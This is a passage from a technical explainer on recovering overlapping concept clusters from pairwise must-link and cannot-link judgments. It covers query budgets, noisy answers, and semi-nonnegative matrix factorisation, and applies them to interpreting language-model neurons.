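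Suppose we enter the three answers about a, b and c as similarities, with 1 for each must-link and 0 for the cannot-link:

| Labels of a, b and c | Disagreement, share one | Disagreement, Jaccard |
|---|---|---|
| {1}, {1}, {2} | 1 | 1 |
| {1}, {1}, {1} | 1 | 1 |
| {1}, {1, 2}, {2} | 0 | 1 |

The share-one score identifies the overlapping solution, but the Jaccard score doesn't, because b shares only half of its labels with a and half with c. Each shortfall adds 0.5 to the disagreement, for a total of 1. By the triangle inequality for Jaccard distances, no choice of labels can give a lower total for these three answers.

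If the annotator instead grades the pairs as 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the overlapping solution has no disagreement, while the partition {a, b} and {c} still has a disagreement of 1. The Jaccard version can therefore recover the overlap, but only if annotators can say how much two inputs have in common. With yes-or-no answers, it would give no reason to prefer the overlapping solution, even though the clusters do overlap in this case.

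Bonchi and colleagues find the labels by improving one item's labels at a time while holding the others fixed. Their method needs only the similarities between items, not their positions, so they could apply it to the paths of moving animals and to protein sequences, where a program can calculate a similarity for every pair. But a person comparing pictures will cover only a tiny fraction of the pairs, and a picture that nobody has compared could take any labels without changing the score.

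## How many constraints recovery takes

Even if someone compared every pair of items without making a mistake, the answers might not determine the clusters, so working out how many answers we could do without might not be the only problem. Huleihel and colleagues studied the hardest form of this problem, where an algorithm has the answers but no other information about the items. For neural activations, this means ignoring the activation matrix and using only the must-links and cannot-links.

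### Seven animals and three kinds of answer

The example has seven animals: a tiger shark, a grizzly bear, a blue whale, a bush dog, a giant octopus, an ostrich and a Komodo dragon. The four clusters are mammals, non-mammals, marine life and land-dwellers, and each animal belongs to exactly two of them. Of the 21 pairs, 15 share at least one cluster and six share none.

Huleihel and colleagues consider three main kinds of answer, where q is the chance that a noisy answer is wrong:

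| Kind of answer | Bear and dog | Bear and whale | Bear and shark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count of shared clusters | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Yes or no | yes | yes | no |
| Noisy yes or no | yes, with probability 1 − q | yes, with probability 1 − q | no, with probability 1 − q |

If we know that there are at most four clusters, the 21 yes-or-no answers determine all of them. The shark and the octopus have the same answers with every other animal, so we can group them as one type. Likewise, the bear and the dog form a second type, and the ostrich and the dragon a third. The whale is the fourth. The shark type shares no cluster with the bear type, and the whale shares none with the ostrich type, so no cluster can contain more than two types. Each of the other four pairs of types must share a cluster, so each pair needs a separate one, which accounts for all four. Without a limit on the number of clusters,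 the private clusters of the previous section would also fit the answers.

### When complete answers are ambiguous

Even a complete set of counts can leave the clusters undetermined. Consider two ways of clustering four pictures:

- {1, 2, 3, 4}, {1, 4}, {2, 4} and {3, 4}
- {1, 2, 4}, {1, 3, 4}, {2, 3, 4} and {4}

Both have four clusters and the same co-membership matrix:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
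| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

In the first clustering, pictures 1, 2 and 3 all share one concept. In the second, each pair of them shares a different concept. Even if a person told us how many concepts each picture has and how many each pair shares, we couldn't tell which clustering is right, because the counts are the same in both. Huleihel and colleagues note that finding general conditions for a unique answer is related to an unsolved problem in geometry, so they make assumptions about how the clusters overlap.

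Asking whether pictures 1, 2 and 3 all share a cluster would settle this case, because they share one under the first clustering and none under the second. Huleihel, Mazumdar and Pal (2021) use triplet questions for a similar purpose in *Fuzzy Clustering with Similarity Queries*. They show that pairwise answers can replace direct questions about membership only if there are many pure items, and that asking some triplet questions at the start removes this requirement. The number of triplet questions grows with the cube of the number of clusters, so ten clusters would take roughly a thousand.

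Asking only whether two items share a cluster gives less information than counting the clusters they share, and it can't reveal a cluster that lies entirely inside another. Two tabbies are both cats, so the answer for them is "yes" whether or not there is a separate tabby cluster. Counts would distinguish the two cases, because with a tabby cluster, two tabbies would share two clusters, while a tabby and a Siamese would share only one. Nested concepts are common, so this is a serious limitation for interpreting networks.

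Adding more clusters doesn't make recovery easier. *Thresholds for Reconstruction of Random Hypergraphs From Graph Projections* (2025) studies how to recover randomly placed groups of equal size when we know only which pairs share a group. It proves that a method that recovers the groups exactly at one density can be adapted to any lower density. The proof adds random groups to the sparse problem until it looks like the dense one.

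### Inferring counts from yes-or-no answers

Huleihel and colleagues' main algorithm for yes-or-no answers relies on third items. If two items share many clusters, more of the other items should share a cluster with both. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Choose a random sample of items and ask about every pair in it.
2. For each pair, count the third items in the sample that have a "yes" with both, and use this number to infer how many clusters the pair shares.
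3. Find memberships for the sampled items that reproduce these inferred counts.
4. Ask about each remaining item paired with every item in the sample, infer the counts in the same way and solve for the item's memberships.

Suppose that there are ten clusters and each item belongs to exactly two, with all 45 combinations equally likely. If one item belongs to clusters 1 and 2 and another to clusters 3 and 4, a third item has a "yes" with both only if it has one cluster from each. Four combinations qualify. If the two items instead belong to 1 and 2 and to 1 and 3, the third item can have cluster 1 and any other, or clusters 2 and 3, which makes ten combinations. The expected numbers are:

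| Clusters the pair shares | Combinations with a "yes" to both | Expected number among 450 third items |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 of 45 | 40 |
| 1 | 10 of 45 | 100 |
| 2 | 17 of 45 | 170 |

Chance typically moves these numbers by about ten or less, so 450 third items are usually enough to classify one pair. Classifying millions of pairs without a mistake takes a much larger sample. A variant works even when the error rate q is unknown, because the numbers still fall into three separate groups.

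The inference depends on clusters combining at random. In a larger collection with the same four types of animal in equal numbers, half of the third animals would have a "yes" with both a bear and a whale, which share one cluster. The same proportion would have a "yes" with both a bear and a shark, which share none. The method couldn't distinguish the two pairs using only the third animals, however many there were, because no animal is both a mammal and a non-mammal. The direct "no" for the bear and the shark would distinguish them if the answers were correct, but it might not if they were noisy. Concepts in a network can exclude one another in the same way.

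### A budget for 3,072 neurons

Suppose a layer has 3,072 neurons, and each neuron takes part in exactly two of ten concepts, chosen at random. The layer has 3,072 × 3,071 / 2, or about 4.7 million, pairs of neurons. The same arithmetic would apply to 3,072 inputs with two concepts each.

Counting the possible memberships gives a minimum number of answers. Each neuron has one of 45 combinations of concepts, so specifying all the memberships takes 3,072 × log₂ 45, or about 16,870 bits. For a given neuron, 28 of the 45 combinations contain neither of its concepts, so a random pair shares a concept with probability 17/45. A yes-or-no answer with these odds carries 0.956 bits on average, so recovery takes at least 16,870 / 0.956, or about 17,600 answers. Answers to better-chosen questions could carry up to one bit each, which would lower the minimum only to about 16,900. At five seconds per answer,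 even the minimum would take about 24 hours.

The number that guarantees success is far larger. If δ is the allowed chance of failure and there are no wrong answers, Huleihel and colleagues' formula for the sample size s becomes:

s > 2 × (45/6)² × ln(2n²/δ)

The 6 is the difference between the first two rows of the previous table, 10 − 4. With n = 3,072 and a 1% chance of failure (δ = 0.01), the sample has about 2,400 neurons, and the algorithm needs about 4.5 million answers. If δ rises to 1, the formula still gives 4.0 million, although the result guarantees nothing because it allows certain failure.

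Formulas of this kind tend to overestimate the sample needed. In the paper's simulation with 1,000 items and eight clusters, a sample of 400 was enough when the answers had no noise, while the formula gives more than 1,400. But a sample of 400 still means asking about 64% of all pairs.

Recovery takes fewer answers when there are pure items. If every cluster has at least one, an item is pure exactly when any two items that share a cluster with it also share a cluster with each other. A mixed item fails this test because it shares clusters with pure items from two different clusters, and those pure items share no cluster with each other. Once we have found a pure item, its cluster consists of that item and every item that gets a "yes" when paired with it. If at least 5% of the neurons are pure for each concept, a sample of 207 neurons is enough, and recovery takes about 0.6 million answers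 in total.

However, if 5% of the neurons are pure for each of ten concepts, half of the neurons are pure, which contradicts the assumption that every neuron has two concepts. The 0.6 million figure therefore applies to a different, easier layer. If only 1% are pure for each concept, the total rises to 2.6 million.

Huleihel and colleagues have another method for items that belong to at most two clusters, and it doesn't need pure items. It searches for clusters consistent with every answer in the sample, without putting any item in more than two. In the layer with two concepts per neuron, a sample of about 100 would be enough, and the method would need roughly 0.3 million answers in total. However, Huleihel and colleagues describe the search as computationally hard, and they avoided it in their own experiments.

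| Method or assumption | Answers | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum from counting possibilities | 17,600 | 0.4% |
| One concept per neuron | about 31,000 | 0.7% |
| Exhaustive search, two concepts per neuron | 0.3 million | 6% |
| 5% pure neurons for each concept | 0.6 million | 13% |
| Counting third items, 1% chance of failure | 4.5 million | 95% |

The second row is for a partition. *Clustering with Non-adaptive Subset Queries* (2024) puts the number of questions on the order of nk, for n items and k clusters, if each question can depend on earlier answers. Fixing all the questions in advance requires more of them. *Learning Partitions with Optimal Query and Round Complexities* (2025) shows that if someone sorts up to s items into groups for each question, the number of questions fixed in advance is proportional to n²/s². Sorting ten pictures at a time would take far fewer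 questions than comparing pairs, though each would take longer. But these results, like those in *Randomized Algorithms for Learning Partitions with Near Optimal Query Complexity* (2026), assume that every item belongs to only one cluster.

Pair questions also require more answers than asking about named concepts. If someone could list the ten concepts, asking whether each neuron takes part in each one would need only 30,720 answers, about a tenth of the exhaustive search's total. Pair questions are therefore worth using only when nobody has such a list.

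### The information in a yes and a no

An answer that had probability p carries −log₂ p bits, so an unlikely answer tells us more. As the overlap increases, "yes" becomes common and loses most of its value:

| Concepts per neuron, out of ten | Chance of a "yes" | Bits in a "yes" | Bits in a "no" | Average bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17/45 = 38% | 1.40 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 85/120 = 71% | 0.50 | 1.78 | 0.87 |
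| 4 | 195/210 = 93% | 0.11 | 3.81 | 0.37 |

Suppose we know one neuron's concepts and ask whether a second neuron shares any of them (a must-link) or none (a cannot-link). With two concepts per neuron, a must-link leaves 17 of the 45 possible combinations for the second neuron, and a cannot-link leaves 28. With three, a must-link leaves 85 of the 120 combinations and a cannot-link leaves 35, so the cannot-link rules out more.

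When the number of concepts per neuron rises from two to three, the average falls only slightly, and the minimum number of answers rises from 17,600 to about 24,400. The effect on the algorithm is much greater. The proportion of third neurons with a "yes" to both members of a pair rises from 9% to 45% if the pair shares no concepts, and from 22% to 50% if it shares one. According to the formula, telling such similar proportions apart with a 1% chance of failure requires a sample of about 17,000 neurons, more than five times as many as the layer has.

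With many more concepts, a "yes" becomes much more informative than a "no". If each neuron takes part in two of 1,000 concepts, only 0.4% of random pairs share one. A "yes" then carries almost eight bits, but nearly every answer is a "no", which carries almost none. The average is 0.04 bits per answer, which raises the minimum for random pairs to about 1.5 million answers. Real networks are probably closer to this case, since the autoencoders described earlier have thousands of latents. Choosing which pairs to ask about becomes essential, and an algorithm can find likely matches among so many pairs only if it has information besides the answers.

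### Where pure items exist

Every concept must have its own pure item. A layer with superposition has fewer neurons than features, so some features must lack a pure neuron. In the triangle example, both neurons are polysemantic, so neither is pure.

Even in a layer with superposition, the human concepts on a short list could have neurons that are pure with respect to that list. But we would have to know that those neurons were pure, and people find it hard to judge what a neuron responds to.

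The condition is more plausible for inputs because we can collect as many as we like. Suppose that ten concepts each appear independently in 5% of pictures. Each concept then appears alone in about 3.2% of pictures, so nearly a third of all pictures are pure. Another 60% contain none of the ten concepts, and 9% contain several.

This works only because the list of concepts is short. If 1,000 concepts each appeared at the same rate, the average picture would contain 50 of them, and almost none would contain just one. An annotator who counted every similarity would then find almost no single-concept pictures, so the clusters will depend on which similarities the annotator is told to count, as well as on the network.

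### A test on film genres

Huleihel and colleagues tested their method on MovieLens, a dataset from a film recommendation service. They used the 3,470 films that had one or two of the genres mystery, drama, science fiction, horror and crime, and answered the questions from the genre labels. The algorithm looked for groups of sampled films in which every pair had a "yes", then compared every other film with the sampled ones. They ran 50 trials for each sample size and counted the wrong entries in the resulting co-membership matrix.

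The average number of errors almost reached zero at about 300,000 answers (5% of the 6.0 million pairs), and all 50 trials were perfect at 1.2 million (20%). The paper's percentages are half as large because its total counts each pair twice. With up to three genres per film, there were 5,082 films, and the same results took 600,000 and 1.5 million answers.

The method did better than its guarantee, and its errors fell quickly well before recovery was perfect, so fewer answers may be enough for anyone who needs only approximate clusters. But 300,000 answers is about 86 per film, while asking directly about each of the five genres would take only five. The answers also came from fixed labels, so the test didn't include the disagreements people would have about whether two films belong together.

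A second test used counts and replaced crime with IMAX. The algorithm repeatedly drew five films at random until their counts gave five independent equations, then compared every film with those five. The comparisons took only 16,350 answers for 3,270 films, since five counts are enough to solve for a film's five memberships. But the average total was 232,126 answers, because finding five suitable films took thousands of attempts. Pure examples of each genre would have worked, so a person who could choose the five films might have avoided most of those answers.

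### Wrong answers

If one answer in ten is wrong, the average information in a yes-or-no answer for the 3,072 neurons falls from 0.96 to 0.50 bits, and the minimum number of answers rises from 17,600 to about 33,500. The sample required by the counting algorithm grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2q)⁴, where q is the fraction of wrong answers. This factor is about 2.4 when q is 0.1. For a 1% chance of failure, the algorithm would need about 5,900 neurons, more than the layer has, so even asking about every pair in the layer wouldn't satisfy the guarantee.

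These calculations assume that mistakes on different pairs are independent. A person who doesn't recognise a Siamese as a cat will make the same mistake on every pair with a Siamese. More answers from that person wouldn't correct it, and the algorithm might infer a separate Siamese cluster.

Alghamdi and colleagues, whose method for detecting suspicious constraints appeared in the previous section, also measured how wrong answers affect the final communities. They reversed some of the correct answers, setting the number at 10% of the smaller of the must-link and cannot-link sets. They then compared three versions of a community-finding method: without constraints, with the noisy constraints, and with the constraints left after a cleaning step. The scores are normalised mutual information, as in the earlier community experiments:

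| Networks | No constraints | Noisy constraints | Cleaned constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 1,000 members, clearer communities | 0.527 | 0.484 | 0.565 |
| Synthetic, 1,000 members, less clear communities | 0.388 | 0.430 | 0.483 |
| Synthetic, 5,000 members, clearer communities | 0.533 | 0.316 | 0.566 |
| Synthetic, 5,000 members, less clear communities | 0.451 | 0.343 | 0.530 |
| Amazon | 0.957 | 0.956 | 0.956 |
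| YouTube | 0.627 | 0.778 | 0.818 |
| DBLP | 0.897 | 0.892 | 0.921 |

The noisy constraints gave much worse results than no constraints on the larger synthetic networks, but they still helped a great deal on YouTube. Cleaning the constraints improved results everywhere except on Amazon, where the method often chose more than 2,000 must-links and fewer than 100 cannot-links. All the wrong constraints were cannot-links, and they outnumbered the correct cannot-links, so the cleaning step had no reliable majority to learn from.

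The same thing can happen whenever one kind of answer is rare. With 1,000 concepts and two per neuron, 1,000 random pairs contain about four that share a concept. An annotator who is wrong only 1% of the time would produce about four correct must-links and ten false ones, so most of the must-links would be wrong. Asking a second person about every "yes" would remove most of these mistakes with little extra work, because there would be only about 14 pairs to check.

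### What the activations contribute

Recovery takes so many constraints for 3,072 neurons because the answers have to select one of 45^3,072 possible sets of memberships. We can use the activation matrix to rule out most of these if we assume that each concept corresponds to a direction and that few concepts are active at once. A yes-or-no answer can at best halve the remaining candidates, so choosing between two, such as the triangle of features and its opposite, takes at least one answer, and choosing among 1,000 takes at least ten.

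Huleihel, Mazumdar and Pal show how using items' positions can reduce the number of answers needed in fuzzy clustering, where each item's memberships add up to one. Their method first estimates the centre of each cluster by asking about a random sample. It then sorts the items by their distance from a centre and assumes that membership never increases with distance. A binary search can then find where membership falls below a chosen level. Each step queries the middle item and discards the half that can't contain the boundary. This takes about 12 questions for 3,072 items, and doubling the number of items adds one more.

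The full guarantee in *Fuzzy Clustering with Similarity Queries* is still impractical because, under the usual settings, the bound for estimating the centres grows with the ninth power of the number of clusters. For ten clusters, that is a factor of a billion. The useful result is that the number of answers needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of items, provided the assumption about distance holds.

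Superposition can break that assumption. In the triangle example, the input with only feature 1 and the two inputs that mix it with one other feature are centred at (0.67, 0). Each mixture is 0.88 from this centre, but the empty input at (0, 0), which lacks the feature, is only 0.67 away. A binary search based on distance would therefore put the boundary in the wrong place.

A few constraints can't recover overlapping clusters by themselves. They can only help us choose among the solutions that the geometry of the activations and our assumptions about it already allow. If those solutions are all partitions, adding more constraints won't produce an overlapping one, so we need a method that can propose overlapping clusters.

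## Fitting overlapping clusters with a pairwise penalty

K-means can't produce overlapping clusters because each of its codes has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. *Semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation*, or semi-NMF, removes that restriction by approximating the activation matrix as H ≈ ZY, where the entries of Z can be any numbers and those of Y can't be negative. Each column of Z describes a feature by how much each neuron contributes to it. Each column of Y is the code for one input and gives the amount of each feature in that input. A neuron can contribute to several features and an input can contain several features, so the method allows both kinds of overlap.

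### From k-means to semi-NMF

Ding, Li and Jordan (2008), in *Convex and Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations*, derive the method from k-means. If Z holds the cluster centres and Y the cluster labels, the k-means error is ‖H − ZY‖², the sum of the squared entries of H − ZY. Letting the entries of Y take any non-negative value can lower this error but not raise it. Requiring the rows of Y to be orthogonal gives k-means again. The products of matching entries in two orthogonal rows sum to zero, and none of them is negative, so each must be zero and no two features can occur in the same input.

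Ordinary *non-negative matrix factorisation* (NMF) requires H and Z to be non-negative as well. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, calls it unsuitable for neural activations, which can be negative, and warns that preprocessing may distort the structure of the activation space. Ding and colleagues tried the simplest fix, adding a constant to every entry, on a dataset with two classes. The accuracy of semi-NMF fell from 59% to 50%, no better than guessing.

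Their algorithm for semi-NMF alternates between the two matrices:

1. Run k-means, write the cluster labels into Y as zeros and ones, and add 0.2 to every entry.
2. Hold Y fixed and compute the best Z, which is HYᵀ(YYᵀ)⁻¹.
3. Hold Z fixed and multiply each entry of Y by the matching entry of √( ([ZᵀH]₊ + [ZᵀZ]₋Y) / ([ZᵀH]₋ + [ZᵀZ]₊Y) ).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the error stops falling.

Here [X]₊ is the matrix X with its negative entries set to zero, and [X]₋ holds the absolute values of the negative entries, with zeros elsewhere. A coefficient grows if the numerator is larger than the denominator and shrinks if the numerator is smaller, but it never becomes negative. Neither update raises the error, but the result may be only a local minimum.

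Semi-NMF grouped items more accurately than k-means on all seven datasets. One comparison is doubtful because the reported accuracy of k-means is 42% on a dataset with two classes, where swapping the labels would give 58%. On the other six datasets, the gain ranged from 2 to 14 percentage points.

However, the codes were far from sparse. Between 82% and 99.9% of the coefficients were effectively above zero, so nearly every item contained some of nearly every feature. *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) therefore adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the coefficients, on the grounds that only a few concepts should be present in each sample.

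### Results on language models

*Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) reports the most direct test on language models. It factorises the activations of *MLP layers*, the parts of a language model that contain its neurons in the usual sense. An MLP layer multiplies each neuron's fixed output vector by that neuron's activation and adds the results to the *residual stream*, the running vector that carries information through the model. A column of Z therefore has a definite effect on the model, because it adds the sum of its neurons' output vectors, weighted by the column's entries, to the residual stream.

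Shafran and colleagues use almost the same two updates, but add a small constant to YYᵀ to keep the inverse stable. At each step, they also keep only the largest 1% of entries in each column of Z by absolute value and set the rest to zero. Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons in each MLP layer, so about 143 remain in each feature. For GPT-2 Small, which has smaller layers, they keep 5%. Each feature therefore uses few neurons, but this doesn't limit how many features an input can have.

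They started the fit from random numbers. Starting from k-means gave similar scores and took fewer than half as many iterations on average, 1,484 instead of 3,325. The training text was 200 sentences that GPT-4o-mini wrote to illustrate 20 concepts. They extracted between 100 and 400 features per layer from these sentences.

The test of whether a feature detects a concept used sentences written by GPT-4o-mini. The model described what the feature's strongest inputs had in common, then wrote five sentences that fit the description and five that didn't. The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the feature's average similarity to the matching sentences to its average similarity to the others, so zero means no difference. More than three quarters of the features scored above zero. In Llama, the average score was 2.99 in the first layer, 0.81 in layer 12 and 0.48 in the last layer. In layer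 12 and the last layer, the spread of scores between features was larger than the average, so many features barely separated the two sets of sentences.

These scores were similar to or better than those of large published sparse autoencoders, and better than those of small autoencoders with 100 latents trained on the same 200 sentences. The small autoencoders are a weak baseline, because the 252 that Shafran and colleagues trained tended to produce latents that were either active too often or never active. The published autoencoders had a different disadvantage, because they learned their latents from ordinary text, while semi-NMF worked on sentences written to express clear concepts.

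A second test, *steering*, measures whether a feature affects what the model writes. Shafran and colleagues amplified one feature while the model continued the prompt "I think that". They tried seven strengths in both directions, with eight continuations each. GPT-4o-mini rated the continuations from 0 to 2 for fluency and for how well they expressed the concept. Each feature's result came from its best setting.

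Semi-NMF features steered better than features from both kinds of autoencoder in every layer tested. They also often matched or beat *difference-in-means*, a supervised method that subtracts the average activation on 72 neutral sentences from the average on 72 sentences about the concept. But most semi-NMF features still didn't steer well. In Llama, the combined score for concept and fluency ranged from 0.10 in the first layer to 0.45 in layer 23, out of a maximum of 2.

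Keeping only 1% of the neurons mattered more for steering than for detection. Keeping 10% gave slightly higher detection scores in four of six layers, but keeping 1% gave better steering in all five layers where both were tested. *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls semi-NMF competitive with sparse autoencoders on small evaluations and notes that systematic large-scale comparisons remain limited.

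### Neurons shared by the days of the week

Some of the features shared neurons. Shafran and colleagues took the features for the seven days of the week and counted how many of their strongest neurons each pair shared. The result resembles a co-membership matrix, with features as the items and neurons as the clusters. All seven days shared a core set of neurons, Saturday and Sunday shared more with each other than with the other days, and each day had neurons of its own.

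They then amplified these groups in GPT-2 Large and measured the change in the model's *logits*, the scores it gives to possible next tokens. Amplifying the core raised the logits for all seven days by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons exclusive to one day raised that day's logit by 0.5 to 4.5 and lowered the other days' logits in 40 of 42 cases. The separation wasn't perfect, since Thursday's neurons raised the logit for "Wednesday" by 0.6, slightly more than Tuesday's neurons raised the logit for "Tuesday".

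The pattern extended beyond weekdays. Factorising the features again with fewer columns produced broader features that combined several narrow ones. In Llama, a broad feature promoted 46% of the tokens that its narrow features promoted most strongly, compared with 5% for randomly matched features. In Gemma-2-2B, the figures were 37% and 0%.

This affects what a must-link can mean. A person would probably say that a sentence about Monday and a sentence about Tuesday belong together. If the factorisation has a separate column for each day, the codes of the two sentences may share nothing, even though the two columns share neurons. The overlap is then in Z, not Y. A must-link on the codes would push the factorisation to create a weekday feature as well, and the core neurons suggest that the network has something for such a feature to represent. But a factorisation with seven separate day features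 isn't wrong, so a broken must-link doesn't prove that the features are wrong.

### Adding the pairs

Semi-NMF can include pair statements by adding a penalty for each one that the codes break. The following combination is a proposal, and nobody appears to have tested it on a network's activations. If yₐ is the code of input a, the quantity to minimise is:

J = ‖H − ZY‖² + α Σ over cannot-links of yₐ · y_b + β Σ over must-links of max(0, τ − yₐ · y_b) + λ × (sum of the entries of Y)

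The weights α, β and λ set the importance of cannot-links, must-links and sparsity. The dot product yₐ · y_b plays the same role as mᵢ · mⱼ did for the membership matrix. Because Y has no negative entries, the product is zero exactly when the two inputs have no feature in common. This wouldn't hold for signed codes, since (1, 1) and (1, −1) share both features but have a product of zero. The penalties therefore follow the share-one reading, and the threshold τ sets how much overlap is enough.

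The columns of Z also need a fixed length, such as one. Otherwise, halving every code and doubling every column of Z would leave the fit unchanged and cut each cannot-link penalty to a quarter of its value, without changing which features any input has.

Cannot-links only add one term to the denominator in step 3 of the algorithm. For each feature of input a, the term is α/2 times the sum of that feature's coefficients in all the inputs that a has cannot-links with. It shrinks a's coefficient if those inputs have the same feature. Ding and colleagues' argument that this step never raises the error also covers the new term, although rescaling the columns of Z afterwards can raise J again.

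A must-link whose product is still below τ adds β/2 times the partner's coefficient to the numerator. Because the update is multiplicative, a coefficient of zero stays at zero, so the update can strengthen a shared feature only if both inputs already have nonzero coefficients for it. This is a good reason to start with every coefficient above zero, as Ding and colleagues do.

### What one cannot-link decides

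Suppose a layer has three neurons and two features, (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1). Neuron 2 takes part in both. Input a contains only the first feature, c contains only the second, and b contains both:

a = (1, 1, 0), b = (1, 2, 1), c = (0, 1, 1)

The true features reproduce these inputs exactly, but so do many others. For any e between 0 and 1, we can replace the two features with:

z₁ = (1, 1, 0) − e(0, 1, 1) and z₂ = (0, 1, 1) − e(1, 1, 0)

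Adding e times z₂ to z₁ cancels the second feature and leaves (1 − e²) times the first. The code of a is therefore (1, e)/(1 − e²), the code of c is (e, 1)/(1 − e²), and b's code is their sum. None of these numbers is negative, so semi-NMF has no reason to prefer one value of e over another. These are the results for the true features and for e = 0.5:

| e | z₁ | z₂ | Code of a | Code of b | Code of c | yₐ · y_c | yₐ · y_b |
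|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | (1, 0.5, −0.5) | (−0.5, 0.5, 1) | (1.33, 0.67) | (2, 2) | (0.67, 1.33) | 1.78 | 4 |

(The columns of Z are left unscaled to keep the numbers simple. Scaling them to length one changes the products but not which of them are zero.)

With e = 0.5, both features are wrong. The first appears to involve a negative response from neuron 3, which is actually unrelated to it. Every input also appears to contain both features, because only e = 0 gives any zeros. This may be part of why Ding and colleagues found such dense codes.

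Now suppose a person says that a and c have nothing in common. The product of their codes is 2e/(1 − e²)², which is zero only when e = 0, so the cannot-link constraint selects the true features. Any positive α is enough because the true features have neither a fitting error nor a penalty. The constraint also rules out exact fits outside this family. There are only two features, so if the codes of a and c share neither, a must be a multiple of one and c a multiple of the other.

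The must-links between a and b and between b and c don't help, because those pairs share features at every value of e. The product of the codes of a and b is 1/(1 − e)², which grows with e, so an unlimited reward for overlap would favour the wrong features. This is why the must-link term stops at τ.

The correction also applies to inputs that nobody has compared. For example, a new input with three times as much of the first feature is (3, 3, 0). Its code is (4, 2) when e = 0.5, which wrongly includes the second feature, but (3, 0) when e = 0.

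In this example, though, a sparsity penalty on the codes would have given the same answer without any pairwise constraints. The codes have four non-zero entries at e = 0 and six at any other value. With columns of length one, the coefficients add up to 5.7 for the true features and 9.8 for e = 0.5. Favoring features that use few neurons is less reliable. The features (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, −1) also fit exactly and use two neurons each, as the true ones do. With them, a is a mixture of both features and c contains only the first, so the cannot-link constraint rules them out.

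A cannot-link is more useful when competing sets of features are equally sparse. In the triangle example, the three true features and their opposites both need nine non-zero coefficients to explain the six points on the circle. The cannot-link between (1, 0) and (−0.5, 0.87) adds no penalty under the true features, but it adds a penalty of α under the opposites, because the two points then have codes (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1), which share the third feature.

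### Earlier constraints on factorisations

Researchers have added must-links and cannot-links to matrix factorisation before, but mostly to find clusters that don't overlap. *Non-negative matrix factorization for semi-supervised data clustering* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2008) starts from a matrix of similarities between items and adjusts the entries for the constrained pairs. It then approximates the adjusted matrix as GSGᵀ, where row i of G gives item i's association with each cluster.

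This form could represent overlap. If S is the identity matrix, GGᵀ can equal the co-membership matrix of three items where the middle one belongs to two clusters. But Chen and colleagues aim for disjoint clusters and assign each item to the cluster with its largest association, which would discard the middle item's second membership.

Other methods constrain the codes directly. *Semi-supervised Symmetric Non-negative Matrix Factorization with Low-Rank Tensor Representation* (2024) describes an earlier method that follows the share-all reading by penalising the squared distance between the codes of two must-linked items. In the example above, the correct codes (1, 0) and (1, 1) would have a penalty of 1, which the algorithm could reduce only by lowering item b's value for the second feature or raising item a's.

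*Semi-Supervised Information-Maximization Clustering* (2013) comes closer by rewarding the dot product of two items' soft memberships. But those memberships add up to one, so a mixed item must split its membership between clusters, as with the soft assignments described earlier. The codes in Y have no fixed sum, so input b can have a full coefficient for each of its features.

### Overlapping k-means

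Another approach, NEO-K-Means, keeps the cluster centres of k-means but allows several labels per item and lets outliers have none. The user sets the total number of labels and how many items may go without one. Without a fixed total, the algorithm would never assign an item more than one label, because each extra label adds another distance to the error. *Fast Multiplier Methods to Optimize Non-exhaustive, Overlapping Clustering* (Hou, Whang and colleagues, 2016) aims to make NEO-K-Means faster.

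The three inputs a, b and c show the weakness of this approach for activations. Each is at a squared distance of 2 from each of the others. If we allow four labels and two clusters, the clusters {a, b} and {b, c} have a total error of 2, but so do {a, b} and {a, c}, so we can't identify the mixture from distances alone. The cannot-link between a and c would identify b as the mixture, but the centres would still be wrong. The centre of {a, b} is (1, 1.5, 0.5), about 19 degrees away from the true feature, because half of it comes from b.

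*Model-based Overlapping Clustering* (Banerjee, Krumpelman and colleagues, 2005) avoids this by modelling each item as the sum of its clusters' vectors, with each membership either zero or one. With two clusters, only the true features fit the three inputs exactly, so the example would need no constraint. However, a feature can't vary in strength, so an input with half as much of the first feature, (0.5, 0.5, 0), would either need its own cluster or be fitted inexactly.

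Semi-NMF allows both sums and varying strengths. That freedom also lets e take any value, so a method that fits activations better may depend more on constraints or sparsity.

### More features than neurons

The example has fewer features than neurons, whereas superposition involves more features than neurons. *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Gillis and Kumar, 2014) proves that semi-NMF with k features fits at least as well as the best factorisation with k − 1 features and no restriction on signs. An unrestricted factorisation with as many features as neurons can reproduce any matrix, so one extra feature is enough for semi-NMF to do the same. For a layer of 3,072 neurons, 3,073 features are enough to reproduce any activations perfectly, even random noise.

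A good fit is then no evidence that the features are right. In the triangle example, the three true features reproduce every point in the plane, but so do any three directions that surround the origin. The codes aren't unique either, because equal amounts of all three features cancel out. Only the sparsity penalty and the pairs determine which features are chosen, and must-links can conflict with sparsity.

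Shafran and colleagues used at most 400 features in their benchmarks, far fewer than the 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer of even GPT-2 Small. Their results show that semi-NMF can find strong patterns in a small set of sentences, but not that it can separate thousands of features in superposition.

Similar directions cause problems even when there are enough neurons. The tabby and Siamese directions from the earlier example, (2, 1, 0, 1) and (2, 1, 0, 0), differ only in neuron 4. If noise gives a plain Siamese the activations (2, 1, 0, 0.3), its code is 0.3 for the tabby feature and 0.7 for the Siamese feature. Suppose a person asked about breeds has marked this picture and one of a plain tabby as a cannot-link. The features are correct, but the pair still has a product of 0.3, so it incurs a penalty. A small tolerance for cannot-links would keep the penalty from pushing the features away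 from the right answer, but it would also remove the penalty from some pairs that do share a weak feature.

### Choosing the number of features and the starting point

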